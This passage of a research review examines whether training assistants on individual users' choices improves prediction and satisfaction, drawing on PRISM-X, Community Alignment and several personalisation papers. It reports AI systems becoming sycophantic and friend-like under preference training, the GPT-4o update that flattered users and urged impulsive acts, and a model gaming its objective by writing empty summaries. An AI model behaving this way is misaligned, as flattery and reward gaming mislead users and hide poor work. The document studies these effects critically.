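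### What training on picks rewards

P-DPO, variational preference learning and the methods with shared directions all make the user's recorded picks more probable. In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabelled ten annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, so that seven always picked the longer summary and three always picked the shorter one. Training on these picks with P-DPO led the assistant to write long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three.

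The formula always scores a shorter summary higher, so an empty summary gets the highest score. The researchers describe this as the ideal result, but people who pick the shorter of two summaries still want a summary. The training data contained no empty summaries, so these users never had a chance to reject one. An ideal-point model could identify a sensible length, but only if users had sometimes rejected a summary for being too short.

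Developers would notice blank answers immediately, but milder cases are harder to spot. For instance, a model trained on Planorama's picks would learn to leave out steps, and its held-out accuracy would improve as it did so, even though shorter plans worked no better for maths problems. The same training formulas would also work with labels that recorded which plan had led each user to the right answer, but neither PRISM nor Community Alignment contains that information.

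## Prediction tests: does knowing the user improve the forecast of their choices?

A model trained on one user's choices can help an assistant personalise its answers only if it can predict that user's later choices. This is tested by measuring its accuracy on choices held out of training. High accuracy alone is weak evidence of personalisation, because nearly everyone rejects garbled or irrelevant answers, and a model trained on all users' pooled choices learns that too.

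### What to compare a personal model with

A fair test compares a user's own model with a pooled model, to check whether personalising improves the forecast at all, and with another user's model, to check whether the improvement comes from knowing this user. Suppose the pooled model predicts 64% of someone's choices and their own model predicts 67%. If another user's model also predicts 67% of them, the personal method only predicts people in general better, perhaps because it has more parameters.

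A personal model can also predict a user's choices better than the stranger's model but no better than the pooled one. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) examined recommendation systems that give each user their own weights for different kinds of content. Swapping weights between users made the predictions much worse, so the weights contained personal information. But for the least active users in one large dataset, four of the six methods did significantly worse with personal weights than without them. With so little data, errors in estimating the weights probably hurt the predictions more than the personal information helped.

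People's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The highest possible accuracy for these people is between 68% and 80%, depending on how their inconsistency is spread across the pairs. If some choices are completely stable and the rest are random, the limit is 68%. If each person favours one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, they agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model that knew their favourites would be right 80% of the time.

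Prediction accuracy on PRISM also has a limit, although nobody has measured it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some participants gave the same answer very different scores on different occasions. No model could predict both scores from the answer and the user's identity.

### Large gains with constructed users

Knowing the user improves predictions most when researchers or language models have defined that user's preferences in advance. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, only one of which contains choices by real people.

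| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which users disagree | How often each user sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Constructed personas with opposite preferences | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five real annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

The personas in P-SOUPS want opposite things in expertise, amount of information and style, so the majority's choice predicts each persona's choice little better than guessing, and a pooled model can learn almost nothing. When users disagreed this strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. The most accurate method was a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' user vectors. It did up to 6% better than training a separate model for each user.

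For the five real annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, all the methods but one performed about equally well. The other method, which retrieved three of the user's past choices and put them in the prompt, did little better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues suggest that its seven-billion-parameter language model was too weak to work out users' tastes from examples.

Each of the five annotators agrees with the majority at least 81% of the time, which leaves a personal model little room to improve the forecast. These five had judged the most summaries and all followed the same instructions, so ordinary users might well disagree more.

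With only 30 to 300 choices from a new PersonalLLM user, one method also came close to the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data. But these users are reward models, whose choices are always consistent, so each choice reveals more than a real person's would.

Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one user's choices. Its accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% for the constructed users, but by a negligible amount for the real annotators. Further training on artificial choices might do similar damage without any personalisation, so it would have been useful to compare these models with one trained on all the users' choices together.

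### Descriptions that fit any choice

Some researchers start from a description of the user instead of a record of choices. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gave language models pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and asked what kind of person would prefer each one. For a question about taking brownies to a school cake sale, someone who likes direct answers might want a simple yes, while a practical person might want advice on packaging.

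In 91% of cases, GPT-4o correctly identified the answer that a description written by the largest Llama model was meant to justify. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the descriptions. An automated judge rated its answers to people with less common needs as 58% better tailored, on average, than those of a model trained without descriptions. Ten real people who wrote their own descriptions also found its answers better suited to them.

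This shows that a model can learn to follow a description of a user, but not that it can work out the description from the user's behaviour. The language model justified the rejected answers almost as well as the chosen ones (a gap of six points), and an explanation that fits either choice doesn't help predict which one a person will make.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's questions and histories but constructed choices. Each of the 2,830 questions comes from a different user and has a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and one that deliberately left them out, and the benchmark counts the first as the user's choice.

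Without any information about the user, the best general model (Gemini 3 Flash again) identified the right answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. With the list of wishes, it reached 98–99%. The researchers treat this gap of more than 20 points as the improvement that requires knowing the user.

The gap measures how informative the lists are about answers written to match or avoid them, not how much of this a model could learn from a user's history. Adding users' histories directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of likely wishes restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score.

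Ma and colleagues also trained reward models on other data and tested them with and without a profile of the user. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic with a larger Llama model, but in only 5 of 15 with a smaller one. The smaller model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and no profile scored highest on every topic (69–71%). This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether the versions without a profile received other information about the user.

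The two answers also differed in quality, apart from the user's wishes. Human raters scored the rejected answers about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, which may help explain why models did so well without knowing the user.

Accuracy on the benchmark also may not show which reward model would produce the best assistant. Of six reward models, the least accurate one led to the second-best answers, both when it was used to choose among 16 candidate answers and when it was used in reinforcement learning. An automated judge scored the answers on how well they met the users' wishes.

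### Small gains with real people

Gains have been much smaller in tests on real people's choices. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators from the Reddit dataset into two groups, putting people with similar tastes together, and trained a reward model for each group. These models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model.

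These gains are too small to mean much without margins of error, and the researchers did not try dividing the annotators at random. The pooled model was barely better than chance, although the annotators that Dong and colleagues studied usually sided with the majority. The small language model behind it evidently failed to learn what most annotators liked, so it was a poor starting point for learning how they differ.

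Some tests on PRISM use very little data. *EXACT* (2026) sampled ten users with about 20 pairs each. Even a test on all 200 or so pairs would give each accuracy figure a margin of error of about seven points.

Pooled models provide a more reliable baseline. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model correctly predicted 64.0% of 5,402 choices by 278 PRISM participants whose data it had never seen. A much smaller language model trained for the same task scored about three points lower. A personal method that gains a point or two may therefore improve predictions less than a better base model would.

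### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison on real people's choices. In their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, user i's score for answer y to prompt x is

R_i(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_i)

e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and answer. V contains the shared directions, w̄ is the population's weights on them, and δ_i is the difference between user i's weights and w̄. Training fits all three together, and setting every δ_i to zero afterwards gives the pooled model for comparison.

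The researchers applied this to 200 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English. The typical person had made 225. The test covered about 9,000 choices from parts of conversations the model had not seen in training.

The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the choices correctly, and the new model was about three percentage points better. Removing the personal part lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points (±0.19). The entire gain came from the shared direction, V multiplied by w̄.

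Training penalises large personal departures, so Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the penalty had suppressed real ones. They tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal part never improved the forecast. It also didn't improve forecasts for the 141 people who had made at least 200 comparisons or the 37 who had made at least 250.

They then fitted the shared part to 140 people, kept it fixed, and learned only the personal part for the other 60.

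| Choices from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal part | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 (±1.3) |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 (±1.0) |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 (±0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 (±0.3) |

Personalising never improved the forecast, and seemed to make it slightly worse when there were few choices to learn from. The shared direction was again almost three points better than the existing reward model, even though it was built without data from these 60 people.

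The results on PRISM were similar. The shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, while a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's.

The researchers also split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted one shared direction to each half. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. The annotators had much in common, at least in what this kind of model can detect.

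It is less clear what they had in common. The shared direction was most similar to one for confident writing, but the similarity was only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. The measurements also depend on which language model wrote the examples of confident and hesitant text. If they all like confident writing, they might misjudge answers in the same way, since a confident answer can be wrong, but this evidence is too weak to show that they do.

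### Could the method have found personal differences?

A method that finds no personal differences may simply be bad at finding them. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by planting some.

One check used 60 artificial users, who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities and all judged the same answers. In 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, some users preferred one and some preferred the other. The table shows one run.

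| Direction used for the forecast | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another user's | 57.7% |
| The user's own | 91.1% |
| The planted direction itself | 100% |

Users' own learned directions predicted their choices better than other users' directions did, by an average of 40 percentage points over four runs. But only about half of the learned directions resembled their own user's planted direction more than any other user's. The method could therefore predict choices well without recovering exactly what distinguished each person.

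In the other check, the researchers took PRISM's real answers and altered the numbers representing them so that half of the users liked a certain quality and the other half disliked it. With only 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without this planted difference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore contains enough choices per person to detect two groups with opposite preferences.

Both checks used strong preferences, and the artificial users always chose consistently because the researchers had discarded pairs where a user was nearly indifferent. A weak preference expressed inconsistently would be much harder to detect.

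A more serious limitation is that, in both checks, the researchers planted the differences in the same numbers that the method takes as input. The checks show that the method can find a preference when those numbers represent it, but not that the numbers represent what real people disagree about. The reward model that produced them was trained to score answers for people in general, and may have kept little information about, say, whether a reply is religious or secular.

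### A formatting error in earlier results

The null result conflicts with the first report on LoRe, the low-rank method that Eldagla and colleagues built on. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) claimed in *LoRe* that the method predicted better on several datasets and generalised better to new users.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the rejected answer by this punctuation in both the training and test data.

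Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the existing reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues write that, in private correspondence, LoRe's creators attributed the discrepancy to this error. The code had also used the wrong set of numbers from the existing reward model as its starting direction.

Comparing each user's own model with other users' models would have exposed the problem. All of LoRe's shared directions had converged on the punctuation, so any user's weights would have predicted any other user's choices with about 98% accuracy.

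On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorised the choices it was trained on without learning people's preferences. It predicted 99.5% of those choices but only 61% of new ones, three percentage points lower than the existing reward model.

### How strong is the null result?

The test set was large enough to show a gain of several points clearly, so a shortage of test choices isn't the main reason for the null result. With about 9,000 choices, the margin of error would be roughly 0.7 points if the personal part had changed 10% of the forecasts, ignoring differences between users. Community Alignment should also favour personal models, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the answers to bring out differences in values.

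The result is much less certain for other methods and other people. The 200 annotators wrote in English and had done enough paid comparisons to qualify. PRISM covers more people (1,029 in this analysis), but each made far fewer choices. All the results also depend on one existing reward model, which stayed fixed throughout.

The formula also gives each user one set of weights for all topics, so someone who wants religious comfort after a death and secular advice about stage fright may appear to have no preference between religious and secular answers. A more flexible model could represent both preferences, but it would need more choices from each user.

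Held-out accuracy also misses differences in how strongly users prefer the same answer. If one user picks A over B 59% of the time and another does so 79% of the time, the best forecast for both is A. Averaged over the two users, per-user models and a pooled model would both be right 69% of the time. These differences can still change what an assistant writes under guided decoding.

This evidence suggests that two people's choices can differ without revealing a stable difference that this kind of model can use. That weakens the third premise of per-user models, that a model can learn users' picks from the available data. It doesn't show that users have the same preferences, and Eldagla and colleagues don't claim it does.

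### Predicting when personal information is welcome

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had better results with richer information about users. Its 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. For each question, one of three recent models wrote one answer using nine of these memories and another without them. A language model chose the 15 pairs per person in which the memories made the most difference, and participants picked the answer they would rather receive.

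Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and considered the two about equal in the remaining cases. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

The researchers then tried to predict the 291 choices in which participants had found one answer much better.

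| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| Existing reward model that sees the memories | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| New model, general features only | 67.0% |
| New model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| New model, all features | 72.8% |

The existing reward model picked the answer with memories 81% of the time, while participants picked it 45% of the time. Training an assistant with this reward model would therefore encourage more personal references than these users wanted.

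The new model uses features such as length and number of headings, and three about memory: whether the memories are relevant to the question, whether they justify the answer's assumptions about the user, and whether the answer assumes too much. The model is pooled, because it learns one set of weights from everyone's choices, but the memory features let it use personal information. The researchers tested it only on people whose choices it had not seen.

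This is compatible with the null result, because people may largely agree that an assistant should use a memory when it is relevant and avoid guessing about their lives. Applying that rule requires knowing facts about the user, but not learning each user's taste in answers.

The evidence for the memory features is still thin. They raised accuracy by 5.8 points over the general features, or about 17 of the 291 choices. The study also excluded slight preferences, which participants had repeated only 59% of the time. But the model's forecasts were right 89% of the time on the quarter of choices where it was most confident. A developer could restrict such a model to the cases where it is confident.

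### What a decisive test would need

A better test would have several hundred people judge answers to their own questions, as these 87 did, but each person would make a few hundred choices. Everyone would also judge a common set of answers, so that researchers could see which pairs divide people, and would repeat some choices weeks later to establish the ceiling on prediction accuracy. The common set should include answers that differ in values as well as in tone and detail.

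Researchers would then train two versions of the same kind of model, one on everyone's choices pooled together and one with a separate part for each user. They would test whether each user's part predicts that user's choices in later conversations better than the pooled model or other users' parts do. At least one version should retrain the underlying language model, in case the fixed numbers it uses to represent answers omit what people disagree about. To check that the method works, researchers should test it on artificial users who are as inconsistent as real ones and whose preferences depend on the wording of the answers instead of on those numbers.

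If users' own models predicted their choices clearly better than both strangers' models and the pooled model, the third premise would hold for those people and tasks. If they beat only strangers' models, the differences between users would be detectable but not yet useful for prediction, and more choices from each person might help. If they beat neither, even though the method could detect modest planted preferences, developers would have little reason to keep collecting choices for a separate model of each user.

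## Blind trials with the people the models were fitted to

To find out whether people will like what a personal model writes, they need to talk to a model trained on their own choices, because prediction tests only use answers that already exist. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial in PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM with 530 returning participants from 52 countries. The models had learned from choices the participants had made about two years earlier.

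Each participant talked to four models based on Meta's Llama 3.1:

- The generic model was the eight-billion-parameter version as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the generic model after direct preference optimization on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The personal model had learned from the same choices through P-DPO, and it ran with the participant's own vectors.
- The prompted model had no extra training, but its prompt described the participant.

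The prompted model had four versions, assigned at random. Each had either 8 or 70 billion parameters and used either a demographic description or the fuller profile.

The trial had four rounds, each on a different topic: anything the participant liked, something connected to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing, which was the only topic PRISM had not covered. In each round, participants wrote one opening message, saw all four models' responses side by side and picked the one they liked most. They then chatted with each model for at least two minutes, ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models' anonymous labels changed every round so that participants could not carry an opinion of "Model A" over to the next topic.

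### A clear gain from training and a small one from personalising

In rounds without technical failures, participants picked the personal model's first response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. Random picking would give each 25%.

The next table compares three of the models with the generic one. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the personal and pooled models, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The researchers corrected these values for multiple comparisons, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

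| Measure, relative to the generic model | Personal | Pooled | Prompted | Personal vs pooled (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people picked its first response | 1.46 times | 1.31 times | 0.80 times | 0.054 |
| How often people ranked it first after chatting | 1.70 times | 1.60 times | 0.80 times | 0.31 |
| Rating (0–100) | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 | 0.035 |
| How engaging it was (0–100) | +7.69 | +5.93 | −4.50 | 0.018 |
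| How likely it seemed to know the user's preferences (0–100) | +6.99 | +5.54 | −3.88 | 0.040 |
| Weekly price people would pay | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 | 0.052 |

Participants clearly preferred both trained models to the generic one. But pooled training alone produced three-quarters of the personal model's advantage in ratings, and personalising added the remaining 1.46 points. That is small compared with the variation in a single participant's ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points even after accounting for the model and topic.

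The margin also depends on how the researchers handled technical failures, which affected 6.7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model. A model that failed on its first response lost about 56 points, so the main analysis adjusts for failures statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead excluded the failed conversations, the personal model's advantage exceeded the pooled model's by 0.90 points. The difference was 0.68 points when they excluded every round that contained a failure, and 0.41 when they excluded every participant who experienced one. Each difference is smaller than its margin of error, which is at least 1.3 points. Participants preferred both trained models to the generic one in every version of the analysis.

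In rounds without failures, the researchers estimate that participants would rank the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49–53%).

Even a reliable margin would not prove that the personal model had learned what distinguishes each user. Nobody in the trial talked to a model using another participant's vectors, so P-DPO might instead produce a slightly better model for everyone.

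Participants were poor judges of whether a model had any information about them. They thought the pooled model, which had none, was much more likely to know their preferences than the prompted model, which had a description of them. In 79% of cases, the response they picked as most personalised was also the one they liked most, so by calling a response personalised they may often have meant little more than that they liked it.

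### What people were rewarding

Preference training made the models wordier. First responses averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would pick a response. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons with the generic model while holding length constant.

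| Measure, relative to the generic model | Personal, before → after | Pooled, before → after | Prompted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked for first response | 1.46 → 1.14 times | 1.31 → 1.02 times | 0.80 → 0.98 times |
| Ranked first | 1.70 → 1.19 times | 1.60 → 1.19 times | 0.80 → 1.00 times |
| Rating | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

Length explains much of the trained models' appeal and most of the prompted model's unpopularity. After adjusting for length, the personal model still had a significant advantage over the generic one on all three measures, which the researchers take as a sign that personalising does more than lengthen the text. But the pooled model, which involved no personalising, also kept a significant advantage over the generic one on two of the measures. The personal model's lead over the pooled model fell by half in ratings, to 0.72 points,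 and disappeared in first places. Its small lead in first-response picks was unchanged, as expected, because the two models' first responses were equally long.

This adjustment may remove too much. People write more to a model they enjoy, so the length of a conversation is partly a result of liking the model. A longer answer can also contain more that is useful.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Preference training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. It made the models slightly less willing to take a position. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of the first three traits, even after accounting for length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with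 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

Multiplying each change by its reward gives a rough estimate of what each trait contributed to the ratings, about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the traits may not have caused the ratings. Still, concrete, tailored answers, which may well be more useful, seem to have contributed more than flattery and friendliness together.

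The personal model had the highest average score on all three traits, but the increases were measured by comparing both trained models with both untrained ones, so they are an effect of training on people's choices in general.

### Liking without a measure of benefit

All of these results concern how much people liked the models. Participants judged the models minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether advice about stress reduced it or whether answers about politics were accurate. The subscription prices were also hypothetical. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't address later effects and warn that sycophancy and relationship-seeking may do harm over longer periods. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people liked sycophantic advice but became less willing to repair their relationships after reading it.

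PRISM-X therefore provides little evidence on whether following people's picks does them good. Its results could have been the same whether the personal model helped people more than the pooled one, less, or equally. It does test whether a model can learn enough from someone's choices to write answers that this person prefers, and on average P-DPO barely succeeded.

Participants' behavior gives some further evidence, though it doesn't measure benefit either. They wrote to the personal model first 1.14 times as often as to the generic one, and sent it about 13 more characters per conversation. After correction, the personal and pooled models did not differ significantly on either measure.

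### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Trials like this are expensive, so researchers usually test personal models on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues checked how well that works by having GPT-4o simulate each participant, based on their demographic details, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it chatted with the models itself before ranking them.

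When the simulated users held their own conversations, they as a group ranked the models in the same order as the real participants did: personal, pooled, generic, prompted. When they read the real conversations instead, they swapped only the personal and pooled models, which were almost tied.

They did much worse at reproducing any particular person's ranking. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and

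τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

The upper limit in the comparison comes from the participants themselves, whose ratings and rankings of the same four models did not always match.

| Compared with the participant's own ranking | τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 78% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
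| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

A fixed ranking is a harder baseline to beat than a random one. Based on how often participants ranked each model above each of the others, a program that always ranked the models in the group's overall order of preference would order about 59% of pairs correctly, for a τ of about 0.18. Simulated users who read the real conversations did only slightly better, and those who held their own conversations did worse. Simulating a particular person therefore added little or nothing to the accuracy available from the group's average preferences.

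Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best only 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, this bias largely cancels out over many rankings, but it makes each ranking less accurate.

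The simulated users also tended to raise well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On a 10-point scale of how much they flattered the assistant, simulated users averaged 3.4 and real ones 1.2. In real conversations, a user's flattery tended to make the model's next reply more sycophantic, and a sycophantic reply tended to make the user more flattering. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less sycophantic. A developer who tested for sycophancy with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral that occurs with real people.

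However, simulated users rewarded length, sycophancy and specificity about as much as real users did, so they too would approve of a model that had learned to flatter.

These results are a problem for methods tested only in simulation. For example, Li and colleagues found that P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with ordinary direct preference optimization when GPT-4o was the judge, but the estimate for the real participants was 51%. Li and colleagues' test was also much smaller, so simulation may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4o also doesn't always exaggerate the benefit of personalising, since it swapped the order of the top two models in PRISM-X.

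Simulated users may still be good enough to compare two models that differ in ways most people notice. But showing that a model suits one user better than another requires accuracy about individuals, which this simulation lacked. Kirk and colleagues point out that describing a person to GPT-4o is a simple way to simulate them, and that newer methods train models specifically to simulate people. Those methods would also need to be checked against real people's rankings.

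### Personalised research reports

The same difficulty arose with a different kind of assistant. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built MyScholarQA, which searches scientific papers and writes a report to answer a researcher's question. It first infers a profile of the researcher from papers they have chosen, such as their own. It then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a method they use, and carries out the suggestions they approve.

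In tests with simulated researchers, a language-model judge given a user's profile chose the tool's personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 91% of the time, whichever model had written them. But when five real researchers tried an early version, they liked both kinds about equally. The judge was in effect checking whether a suggestion matched the profile, and a suggestion can match the profile without being one the researcher wants.

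All five did prefer their personalised reports to generic ones. They had also edited their profiles and chosen which suggestions to use, so they may have liked directing the report as much as they liked the tool's guesses about them.

Balepur and colleagues then held 90-minute interviews with 21 users of such tools. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but identified nine kinds of error that the automated tests had missed. For example, some profiles overstated what the person knew, and some suggestions drifted from the question. The researchers asked language-model judges to predict which outputs had satisfied the participants, but the judges never did better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

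This baseline can be hard to beat. If people are satisfied with 73% of outputs, always predicting "satisfied" is right 73% of the time, and a judge that spots some of the bad outputs can still score lower because it wrongly flags good ones. The judges may have learned something about the users, but the result shows they were not accurate enough to replace them. As with PRISM-X, the interviews measured satisfaction, not whether the reports improved anyone's research.

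Balepur and colleagues also reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading language-technology conference in 2025. Of these, 18 used datasets with simulated users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two included a study with the people who would use the system.

### A larger preference for few-shot personalisation

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger preference for a personalised model among real people. Its method, few-shot preference optimization, puts a few of a user's past choices in the prompt. During training, the model is given some of one user's choices and learns to favour the answer that user picked for another question. After training on many users, it can adapt to a new one without further training.

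All the training users were simulated. The researchers had language models write personas that varied in age, gender and region, then choose between answers as those personas would. Early personas were often too vague. One with no stated diet might choose a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers therefore added details until each persona chose consistently.

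The researchers then recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each person first made some choices for the model to learn from, then compared answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred the personalised answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama model, and in 72.3% of comparisons with a model trained to imitate varied answers.

Neither comparison model was trained on pooled preferences, so the trial can't separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of preference training. In the researchers' simulated test, a model trained on pooled preferences beat the original model 72.4% of the time, and the personalised model beat it 82.6% of the time. Pooled training therefore produced about two-thirds of the personalised model's lead over 50%. A pooled model might have won a similar share with the 50 real people, as one did in PRISM-X.

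Singh and colleagues call their human study preliminary. They focused on recommendation-style questions, such as travel questions, and left out questions about values. People may well differ in what they want from a holiday, and a few choices could reveal those differences. That would be an advantage over PRISM-X, where the model had to learn from whatever each person happened to discuss.

### Would a better test favour personal models?

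PRISM-X used small models, so it may understate the benefits of personalisation, especially through prompting. The researchers did not optimise the prompts, and participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter model 6 points lower than the 8-billion one, which suggests a problem with the set-up. The researchers expect prompting to work better with the most capable models, which can probably make better use of a profile. The result for the prompted model is therefore a poor guide to how well today's leading assistants use what they know about a user.

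Model size is a weaker explanation for the near-tie between the personal and pooled models, because both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. A larger starting model might learn more from each person's few choices, but it might also learn more from the pooled choices.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been adapting to users through the topics they raised, especially if returning participants raised the same ones as before. That would explain a small margin even among people with very different tastes. If so, a developer would gain little from storing a separate vector for each user, because the model could infer most of what it needs from the messages alone.

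The results for each topic are a partial test of whether familiar topics hid the benefit of personalising. If they did, the personal model's margin over the pooled one should have been largest for emotional wellbeing, which was a new topic. Calculated from the researchers' estimates, the margin for wellbeing was 1.6 rating points, close to the average, compared with −0.3 when people talked about anything they liked, 1.8 for values and 2.7 for controversies.

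The figures fit better with the idea that personalising matters most when answers express values. But each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the trained models' ratings advantage over the generic model did not differ significantly between topics. A trial devoted to controversial subjects, with several conversations per person, could settle whether the difference between topics is real.

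More data from each person might also widen the margin. The typical PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, on topics of their own choosing, and those were two years old by the time of the trial. Participants' stated wishes had changed little over those two years, so the age of the data is probably less of a problem than the amount. But Eldagla and colleagues found no gain in prediction even for people who had made at least 250 comparisons. Their method relied on a fixed reward model, though, while P-DPO retrains the assistant itself.

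Collecting more choices would depend on users' cooperation. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from ratings and written instructions at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions. But approving of a method in a survey takes much less effort than rating several hundred answers, and most commercial assistants already have the chat history.

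## Assistants with user profiles and memory: effects on agreement and approval

Commercial assistants already personalise their answers, mostly by giving the model information about the user to read. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that tell the model how to behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced a choice of default personalities and a way to steer the assistant with feedback during a conversation.

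Many assistants also have a memory that picks out details from past conversations and supplies them in later ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web searches and that the Meta AI app uses their Facebook and Instagram activity. Companies reveal little about how they extract these details or present them to the model.

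None of these features requires a separate reward model for each user. An assistant that remembers a user is a nurse who likes short answers can skip the basics and be brief. But whether it corrects her when she gets a dose wrong depends largely on training that is the same for everyone. A reward model fitted to her choices could also make the assistant correct her more or less often, depending on whether she tends to pick answers that correct her.

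*Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, a position paper by Tolety, Mika and colleagues, argues that personalising assistants to maximise satisfaction will "almost inevitably" make them sycophantic. The evidence is more mixed than that wording suggests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version.

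ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as those for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some involving memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. If approval makes up 45%, the totals are reversed.

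The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode was a failure of pooled training, since the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from all users together. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. It also said that "a single default can't capture every preference" when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Its response therefore included more user control, along with changes to training and more testing.

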